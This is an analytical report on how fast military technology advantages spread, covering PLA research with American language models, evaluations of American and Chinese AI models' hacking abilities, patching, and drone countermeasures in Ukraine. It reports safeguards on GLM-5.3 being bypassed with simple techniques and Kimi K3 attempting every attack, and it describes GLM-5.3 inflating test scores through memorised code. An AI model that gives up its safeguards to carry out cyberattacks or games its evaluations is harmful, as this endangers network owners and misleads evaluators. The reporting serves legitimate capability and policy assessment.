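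Chinese military researchers have described several obstacles to further use of language models. The models invent facts, and researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that the models' limits could have catastrophic consequences in command systems. The academy's researchers have also complained that there is too little specialised text for training and that state secrets are difficult to use for this purpose. Haver adds that a model trained to conform to Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. An American model might be less biased in this respect, but Chinese officers would have to worry about what its developers had put into it.

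Public evidence could also understate what the PLA has. The PLA's most sensitive purchases presumably never appear on public websites. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so the American models were already old when the papers came out.

| Chinese project | American model | Released | Work published | Age of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xidian and Armed Police | InstructGPT | January 2022 | May 2024 | 28 months |
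| Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2025 | Over 2 years |
| ChatBIT | Llama-13B | February 2023 | June 2024 | 16 months |
| NORINCO simulation | Llama 2 | July 2023 | August 2024 | 13 months |
| AVIC jamming | Llama 2 | July 2023 | October 2024 | 15 months |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 2025 | About 10 to 21 months |

These ages are upper limits on how long the researchers took to use each model. If ChatBIT's paper spent a year in preparation and review, the team finished its experiments only about four months after Meta released Llama. Cheung therefore treats the published work as a minimum for current Chinese capabilities. That is reasonable for research, since the researchers have presumably moved on to better models. But the published work doesn't show that the PLA has fielded anything, because a prototype from 2023 may have been abandoned.

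When a model's weights are released openly, both sides can obtain it on the same day, so the rival's lag in the formula for the usable window is zero and only the two fielding times matter. If Chinese forces took 24 months to bring the model into routine use and American forces took 12, the United States would have a one-year window even though the model was never secret. If the times were reversed, China would have that window. The papers and tenders show roughly when Chinese researchers and units became interested in a model, but calculating the window requires the date when ordinary units began to rely on it. Nobody has published that date for ChatBIT or the DeepSeek systems.

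## How soon rivals match AI hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview

The spread of AI hacking ability is easier to date than the PLA's use of language models, because government testers have run successive American and Chinese models against the same targets. Hacking is also useful to armed forces, which can break into a rival's networks to steal its plans or disrupt its supplies.

A hacker first needs a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program misbehave. The hacker then writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to, for example, run the hacker's own commands. Serious attacks often chain several exploits. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

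Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

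Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and draws a trend line through the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress had continued at its earlier pace, the best models would have reached this level around November 2026.

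Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is measured against a trend, and its lead over the nearest competitor was shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and Epoch AI puts that model two to three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

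Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same experience. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed it in three of ten attempts, but a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six.

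So for a few weeks at most, Anthropic was the only company with a model that could take over a small, undefended network. Its lead in writing exploits lasted longer, but probably not by much. By late June OpenAI had improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that it beat Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. Axios doesn't name the benchmarks, so this is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI was ahead overall. But it suggests that a well-funded laboratory could roughly catch up within 11 weeks without access to Anthropic's model parameters.

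### Short tasks and long attacks

Open-weight models matter more for military diffusion because any government can download them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best ones trailed closed models by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest were suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge, while the eight hardest called for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI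 (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower, and a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

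In the second kind of test, the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, so AISI's headline range slightly understates its lag.

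One possible reason for the longer lag is that small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of completing n steps is:

chance of a complete attack = pⁿ

A model that succeeds at 98 percent of steps would complete a 32-step attack 52 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at 95 percent would complete it only 19 percent of the time. On short tasks the two would look almost the same. This calculation is simplified, because a model can often retry a failed step. Compounding errors also cannot be the whole explanation, because if GLM-5.2 were exactly as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would do equally well on the whole attack. Either the models differ slightly in a way the short tasks didn't detect, or long attacks require something that short tasks don't measure.

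GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI suggests that it may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. The first explanation seems more likely to me, but AISI says such results cannot settle the question.

Some of the difference may also come from the timing of Anthropic's releases. Opus 4.5 came out in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so a model that falls just short of Opus 4.6 can easily be matched with Opus 4.5, which is almost three months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it is based on only a few simulated networks, whereas AISI has many short tasks.

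### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI warned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At first, results for the next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, suggested that they would not. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the best American models.

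| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Models earn partial credit for progress, such as crashing the program or reading restricted memory. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses, which amounts to hijacking the target. K3's 32 percent was all partial credit, which is of little use to an attacker who needs a working exploit, so the gap on this benchmark was even wider than the scores suggest.

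K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times in ten. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker with a 60 percent chance needs three. One success in ten attempts is also too little data to estimate K3's real success rate precisely, and it could be 2 percent or 30 percent.

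A model can fail repeatedly in The Last Ones with little consequence because the network has no security staff or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the end and let the model start from inside the network. On a real military network, the first few failures would probably alert someone. The test shows that K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly protected network, but it provides little evidence about how K3 would perform against a well-defended headquarters.

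The comparison also overstates what an ordinary attacker could get from American models. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone without special access, K3 might have been the more useful hacking tool despite being the weaker model.

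### Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the parameters for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5 percent to 83.8. It was well behind at building exploits, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0. That was still more than double the score AISI and CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, a model only two months older.

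When Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview itself, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026; Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that comparable models "have now arrived". They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts.

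Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for keeping such abilities restricted, so it has a reason to make GLM-5.3 sound dangerous. But a company gains little commercially by announcing that a free model nearly equals its own. CAISI's estimate is also consistent with Anthropic's account. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, roughly where those systems were in April.

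GLM-5.3 was probably still weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 scenarios that each require several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. Even if it had succeeded on every attempt at those three, its overall success rate would be 23 percent. Epoch AI lists 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, although Irregular may have changed the scenarios between the two tests.

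*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another problem with tests of how well models find software flaws. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, and in about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model that has memorized the correct version can spot the change without much skill, but this would not help it find flaws in secret military software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem inflates the scores of both open and closed models and probably distorts the gap between them less than the scores themselves.

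The best evidence on long attacks is the test in which AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Mythos 5. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The test used three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the networks ran antivirus software on every machine, and that K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

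AISI did not compare K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview directly. But Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview, so a model that equals Mythos 5 has very likely caught up with Mythos Preview.

| Ability | First American model | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June | 4 months |
| Progress through The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June | Nearly 7 months |
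| A first complete attack on The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, July | 3 months |
| Building exploits, in Anthropic's test | Mythos Preview, April | GLM-5.3, August | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on better-protected networks | Mythos 5, June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | 4 to 5 months |

Mythos Preview's lead over China in hacking ability lasted four to seven months, depending on whether GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro counts as the first real match. Both possible matches came before late December, when Moonshot was forecast to match Mythos Preview's general ability.

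Open-weight models also matched Mythos Preview sooner than the earlier figures implied. They normally ran four to seven months behind the frontier, so if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, they should have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. They took about half that, so Chinese developers must have made a jump of their own. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Russia, Iran and other countries that could not have trained such a model obtained it on the same day as everyone else.

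### How use and patching wear out a hacking advantage

A lead in hacking can also shrink without anyone copying the model. An exploit works only while the flaw behind it remains unfixed. Even one use gives the victim a chance to record the attack, identify the flaw and report it to the software's maker. The maker can then release a fix (a patch), which disables the exploit on every machine that installs it. An attacker with a good model can replace a lost exploit by finding another flaw and writing an exploit for it.

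Defenders can also fix flaws before an attacker uses them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. A flaw fixed everywhere stays fixed when rivals obtain an equally good model, so a head start of a few months can improve security for much longer than the lead lasts.

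How much safety it buys depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a model of this kind could find, and that any one search by an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each of them. The attacker is almost certain to find something. If defenders fix 95 first, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the remaining five is still:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

With only one flaw left, the chance falls to 20 percent. Most of the benefit in this invented example comes from fixing the last few flaws, which are presumably the hardest to find. An attacker who needs to chain several flaws together would run out of options sooner.

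There is some evidence that heavily checked software can have few flaws left to find. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Few flaws may have remained, or Mythos Preview may have been no better at finding them than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly better at building exploits but is unsure how much better it was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free model use, which may have led to more discoveries. Other models could already find many flaws. By July, Sivesind (2026) had reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude at detecting certain vulnerabilities. The restricted release may therefore have given defenders only a short head start in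 finding flaws, but a longer one before attackers could readily exploit the flaws they found.

### Patches that help attackers

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program and build an exploit for machines that have not yet been updated. This used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

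Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Mythos Preview could turn security fixes into working exploits. It built eight exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, finishing the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes fixes in the source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview had no source code for the core of Windows, but it used 21 fixes to build eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each.

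Windows updates are slow by comparison. In a schedule that Xiao and colleagues use as a fairly quick example, a patch takes seven days to reach 90 percent of an organisation's machines, and a forced restart comes only on day 11. The Firefox exploits ran against only the browser's JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and the tests leave out much of a real attack, such as finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. But they do cover writing the exploit, the step that used to need scarce experts.

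The value of a head start therefore depends on how fast defenders can install fixes. GLM-5.3's parameters were due about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. A company that found a flaw at once, released a fix in week six and had it on every machine by week eight would have finished about 12 weeks before the parameters were due. A factory that updates its control systems once a year might have gained nothing, and would have been worse off after week six because the fix had revealed the flaw. Xiao and colleagues name industrial controls and medical devices as especially exposed. Ships and weapons that receive software updates only during scheduled maintenance would presumably have the same problem.

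Fixes for commercial software also spread to both sides. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, Chinese users can install the patch too, and any American agency that was keeping the flaw for its own use loses it. Project Glasswing probably made the United States safer, but it may also have reduced American offensive power.

Programmers will also keep adding flaws as they write new code, so defenders have to keep searching. Xiao and colleagues think a more durable defense is to rewrite critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and to use hardware protections that block whole classes of exploit. This work takes far longer than patching, but it would leave fewer flaws for a rival to find, even with a better copy of Mythos Preview.

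## Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Using a weapon in Ukraine helps the enemy find a defence against it. Both sides rely most on the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches its video through goggles and flies it into the target. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) puts the average price at $200 to $1,000. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and engineers and Australian officials and experts, attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones.

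### One full cycle

An FPV drone normally needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands and one to send video back. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out one of these links with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If we ignore hills, buildings and the design of the antennas, the strengths of the two signals at the drone compare like this:

control signal / jamming = (pilot's power / jammer's power) × (distance to jammer / distance to pilot)²

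If a pilot's 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a 10-watt jammer in an enemy trench is 1 kilometre from it, the control signal reaches the drone 1/10 × (1/10)² = 1/1,000 as strong as the jamming. Drone radios can pick a signal out of a lot of noise, but rarely that much. The drone is most vulnerable to jamming at the end of its flight, when it is close to the jammer and far from its pilot.

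The enemy first has to learn which frequency the drone uses. It can do this with a receiver within range of the drone in flight, or by recovering a drone that crashed without exploding, so one flight can be enough. Early FPV drones sent plain analogue video, and one interviewee told Molloy that anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch it and see where the drone was heading.

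To jam drones on a new frequency, the enemy needs a transmitter, an amplifier and an antenna that work on it, most of which engineers can buy commercially. Retuning an existing jammer might take days, and designing a new one several weeks. Distribution is probably the slowest step. The front is about 700 miles (1,130 km) long, so if each jammer protected one kilometre, an army would need more than 1,100 to cover it once against a single frequency band.

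Drone makers can respond to jamming by changing frequency, which may require only a different radio module. In 2023 FPV drones mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300 or 400 megahertz up to 1,200. A jammer that had spread its power over the 47 megahertz between the old bands would now have to cover about 900, with roughly a nineteenth of the power at each frequency. Blocking the whole range therefore takes many more jammers, and Molloy reports persistent gaps in coverage along the front.

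Changing the drone's software takes more work but can achieve more. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how Russian soldiers with portable jammers brought down large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones before 2024. In spring 2024 Ukrainian programmers introduced MILELRS and MILBETA on a large scale. These are modified versions of civilian software for a drone's radio receiver and flight controller. The new software encrypted the pilot's commands, switched channels and combined several receivers, and technicians could install it on the civilian components they already used.

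Ukrainian drones stopped crashing, so Russian forces began jamming the video link instead. Ukrainian companies responded with video transmitters on much higher frequencies and with relay drones, which keep the pilot's station away from the jamming. These measures helped, but video jamming was still a serious threat in 2026.

MILELRS and MILBETA were also still in wide use in 2026, about two years after their introduction, which is a long time for software in a war where technology quickly becomes obsolete. Russian engineers had recovered the software, presumably from captured drones, and were working to adapt it for their own side. Its programmers had meanwhile kept improving it, and newer versions show pilots live interference readings so they can avoid a jammer or attack it.

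### What the published cycle times measure

The best-known estimates of the cycle's length come from CEPA (a Washington think tank), Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023) and Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025). The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) describes a trend over time. These sources do not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | What it measures | Reported by |
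|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks to 3 months | Developing a new drone or a defence against one | CEPA |
| About 8 weeks | Time before a system needs an upgrade | Breaking Defense |
| 3 to 6 months | Russia's delay in following Ukrainian innovations | Defense.info |
| 6 months on average | Turning Ukrainian battlefield feedback into better designs | Schwennesen and colleagues |
| 7 months in 2022, 4 to 6 weeks in early 2025 | Time a new technology stays in service | The Strategist |
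| 4 to 6 weeks | Major changes to a Ukrainian long-range drone | Molloy |

The range of two weeks to three months is the judgement of Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the research organisation CNA. He reached it in summer 2025 after surveying the technology in use, but CEPA cites no data for it. At the CSIS event that May, he had said the cycle had shrunk from years to weeks, "and at most several months".

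The eight-week figure comes from two speakers at a 2023 electronic warfare conference. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force was describing the time between one version of a system and the next. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and technology entrepreneur, said everything in his presentation would be obsolete within two months. Both spoke from experience, and neither is reported to have presented data.

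The estimate of three to six months has the weakest support. The Defense.info article gives no source for it and also states that Russia had cut its time to counter a Ukrainian innovation from a month or more in early 2023 to as little as two or three days. Both figures could be right if soldiers find a workaround in days and the army then takes months to adopt it everywhere. The estimate also depends on Ukraine innovating first, but Russia was first to field fibre-optic drones.

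The Strategist gives no source for its trend either. Molloy interviewed people who build these drones, so the four-to-six-week figure is probably somewhat better grounded. All these figures are good enough to establish that adaptation takes weeks or months rather than years, but not how much faster it has become, because nobody has measured the same thing in the same way throughout the war.

A short cycle also does not mean that a drone is useful for only a few weeks. Suppose each version works perfectly until the enemy counters it, then fails completely until the next version arrives. As long as the enemy needs no longer than the makers do:

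share of time the drone works = enemy's time to counter it / makers' time to replace it

If the makers release a new version every eight weeks, the drone works 75 percent of the time when the enemy needs six weeks to counter each version, but only 25 percent of the time when the enemy needs two. The published cycle time would be eight weeks in both cases.

### Jamming of GPS-guided shells and bombs

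GPS-guided weapons rely on satellite signals that are very faint at ground level, so a fairly weak jammer can drown them out. In 2024 The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of how American weapons had performed under Russian jamming. More than half of Ukraine's Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10 percent over the next several months, and Ukraine stopped using the shells that year.

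These figures come from direct observation, which makes them better than most evidence about the war. But Ukrainian forces fired far fewer shells later in the period, and many landed unobserved, so the final hit rate is uncertain.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the fall was much faster. Excalibur went from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks, he said, and a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks (Isegoria, *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, 2024). His percentages are compatible with the Ukrainian ones, but the speeds are harder to reconcile. Six weeks could be the steepest part of a longer decline. The Ukrainian account seems more reliable because it explains how observers counted the hits.

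Two weeks is certainly too short as a general rule for how long each side takes to respond. The United States introduced JDAMs, which are air-dropped satellite-guided bombs, in Ukraine in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming was making some of them miss by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered an improved version in May, Russia increased its jamming, and the hit rate was lowest in July. Each side took roughly two or three months to respond. Even so, JDAMs hit their targets more than 60 percent of the time for much of the year.

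Another American bomb, the GBU-39, did even better. Ukraine first received it in November 2023, and by the last assessments in April 2024, nearly 90 percent had hit their targets. According to the assessments, the bomb succeeded because its small surface area makes it harder to detect and intercept. That may explain why Russia shot down few of them, but it hardly explains why they resisted jamming. A ground-launched version proved ineffective, so the launch method can matter as much as the weapon.

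Complexity makes stealth fighters slow to copy, but it did not protect the Excalibur shell from jamming, which disrupts the signal the shell depends on. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less vulnerable because it also navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

### Fibre-optic drones

A drone can avoid radio by unwinding a glass fibre behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so jammers have no effect and the enemy has no radio transmissions to detect. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, first documented a Russian drone of this kind on 7 March 2024. According to Molloy, Ukrainians replicated it a week later.

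Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted longer than a week, because Ukraine could build an example almost at once but needed many months to produce the drones in large numbers. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had built one in 2022, before Russia fielded them, but had to pay $1,000 for 500 metres of cable. At that price, 15 kilometres would have cost $30,000, at least thirty times as much as an ordinary FPV drone. Ukrainian production of the fibre grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025.

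Russia used the interval to attack Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region with fibre-optic drones, and jammers could no longer protect vehicles there. In September 2025 The Strategist still described Russia as ahead in the widespread use of these drones. Schwennesen and colleagues found that the two sides had also developed the same design differently, with Russian technicians filling the hollow core of the spool with explosives and Ukrainian technicians using the space for electronics.

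The fibre itself has remained immune to jamming since 2024, far longer than any of the published cycle times. The drones' range has also grown. Most flew 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, while later reports give ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia is reportedly aiming for 65.

The main defences against fibre-optic drones are physical. Soldiers shoot them down with shotguns, hang nets over roads and send other drones to intercept them. Dense vegetation also helps, because pilots have to slow down to avoid snagging the cable. The weight of the cable spool reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry. These limits make fibre-optic drones less useful in some places, but no countermeasure has made them obsolete, as jamming did with Excalibur.

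### Machine vision after the radio link fails

Machine vision is another way to complete an attack under jamming. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe a method called pixel lock, which works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until its camera can see the target, preferably from outside the jammer's range.
2. The pilot marks the target, and the drone's computer stores that patch of the image.
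3. In each new video frame, a model gives every candidate patch a score for how likely it is to be the same object.
4. The drone steers towards the patch with the highest score and repeats the process with the next frame.

If the image from a drone's camera is 640 pixels wide and covers 80 degrees, each pixel covers an eighth of a degree. A target 40 pixels to the right of centre requires a turn of about five degrees. At 60 kilometres an hour, the drone flies the last kilometre in a minute, and a camera recording 30 frames a second would produce 1,800 images in that time.

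Expensive weapons have used pixel lock since the 1970s. Cheap drones can now carry it too, usually in a small module with a chip and sometimes its own camera. The American company Auterion and Ukraine's Vyriy Drone have been mass-producing drones with this kind of guidance. Pilots still do most of the flying. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into use in Ukraine"), reported in June that neural networks recognised objects and steered the drone only on the final stretch.

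The most widely quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense (2025) reports her finding that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The article calls this a three- or four-fold improvement, which is true only if the initial rate was 20 percent. If it was 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eight-fold.

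Some users are less impressed. A drone operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told the same outlet that fibre optics had proved far more effective. Later, in October 2026, an enthusiastic user told Radio Svoboda that the AI could detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot might not see at all. The technology has probably improved, but modules also differ in quality. Skilled crews may get the best ones, in which case the average hit rate with machine vision would overstate how much the guidance itself helps.

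The real hit rate determines how much a module is worth. With a $500 drone and a 15 percent success rate, each hit costs about $3,300. A module that raises the rate to 75 percent saves money at any price below $2,000, but one that raises it only to 30 percent has to cost less than $500.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia makes advanced processors, so both depend on imported commercial chips. Ukraine has replaced many other foreign parts. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that nearly all its drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war and around 38 percent did in 2025. Processors are presumably among the hardest parts to replace. But a chip that only has to follow one object in a video can be far less powerful than those used to train a frontier model, and it is much harder to keep from a rival.

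Pixel lock does not help a drone get through a net or past a shotgun. Fog can hide the target from an ordinary camera, and rough ground or smoke can make the model lose track of it. Jamming the video link early enough can also prevent the pilot from marking a target.

Russia also adopted machine vision fairly quickly. The Strategist reports that Russian drones began to carry machine-vision cameras in late 2024, before Bondar's study of Ukrainian guidance appeared in March 2025. These cameras helped reconnaissance drones spot approaching interceptors, which is a different task from steering an attack, so their use does not prove that Russia had equally good pixel lock. Still, any Ukrainian lead in the basic technology was probably short, because Ukraine had retrained publicly available AI models on frontline data and Russia could do the same.

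### The fighting from autumn 2025 to late 2026

Even a change in the weather could give one side an advantage for a few weeks. In October 2025 Russian forces began moving armoured vehicles under thick fog, which most Ukrainian drones could not see through because they had daylight cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December, then fell to four a day by the end of the year. CEPA attributes the decline to the rapid spread of thermal cameras, which detect heat, on Ukrainian drones. That is plausible, although Russia's very heavy losses in December may have slowed the advance anyway.

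Ukraine then retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 and made further gains that spring. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this largely to drones, which Ukraine was using in greater numbers and against targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian radars and jammers, which made it easier for the next drones to get through. They could also use more autonomous guidance, including the Ukrainian TFL-1, which keeps steering a drone toward a target chosen by a human after the data link is lost.

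Ukraine was therefore fielding drones faster than Russia could counter them, at least for a while. But the gains were small. The February advance averaged about 16 square miles a day, well below Russia's peak in December. Nobody has separated the effect of the drones from other factors at the front, and Russia was still attacking in the east.

Air defence changed just as quickly. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time, and cheap interceptors soon became common. Russia responded by flying its drones higher, painting them to be less visible and fitting them with equipment to detect and dodge interceptors. The Lowy Institute reports that Russian forces also studied new Ukrainian capabilities in videos on social media.

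Ukraine's interceptors remained useful despite this. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* describes a two-person crew that shot down 23 Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, in one engagement in March 2026. Each interceptor cost about $2,500. If the crew used one per target, it spent about $57,500 to destroy drones worth about $800,000, using Molloy's price of $35,000 each.

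Russia has since used jet-powered Shaheds, which are harder for a propeller-driven interceptor to catch. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that by October Ukraine had more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv to shoot these drones down on their final approach. Both sides were using AI-powered drones by the end of that month, Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

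### What outlasted the devices

Production capacity has lasted longer than any particular design, because a factory can switch to a new drone when the old one is no longer effective. Molloy puts Ukrainian production at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Horowitz and colleagues estimate four million systems of all kinds for 2025 and expect five to six million in 2026. Higher figures, such as KSE Institute's (2025) 10 million a year, are estimates of factory capacity, which Ukraine lacks the money to use fully.

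Russian figures are even less certain. Bendett told the CSIS audience that Russia probably used up to four million drones in 2024, while Defense.info gives a production goal of 1.4 million for 2025. These numbers are hard to reconcile unless they count different kinds of drones. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia could build up to 2,700 Shaheds a month in 2025, and Russia launched 805 Shaheds and decoys in one night that September.

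Goncharuk told The Strategist that innovation was no longer decisive and that the real competition was in producing more. A few months earlier, Chatham House's *What Ukraine can teach Europe and the world about innovation* (2025) had argued that Ukraine's advantage came from regularly outpacing Russia in the innovation cycle. Fibre-optic drones support Goncharuk's view, since Ukraine had them first but Russia had more of them. MILELRS supports Chatham House's, because a small team's software rescued drones that Ukraine was already building in large numbers, and mass production is of limited use if the enemy can jam the drones.

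Combat data may also be a durable advantage. Ukraine awards drone pilots points for confirmed hits, a system that lets commanders compare units and gives developers material for training AI models. Russia is trying to build a similar system. An engineer may be able to copy the trained model from a captured drone, but the drone does not contain the thousands of hours of video used to train that model. Old data loses some value as vehicles and camouflage change, so the side with the lead has to keep collecting more.

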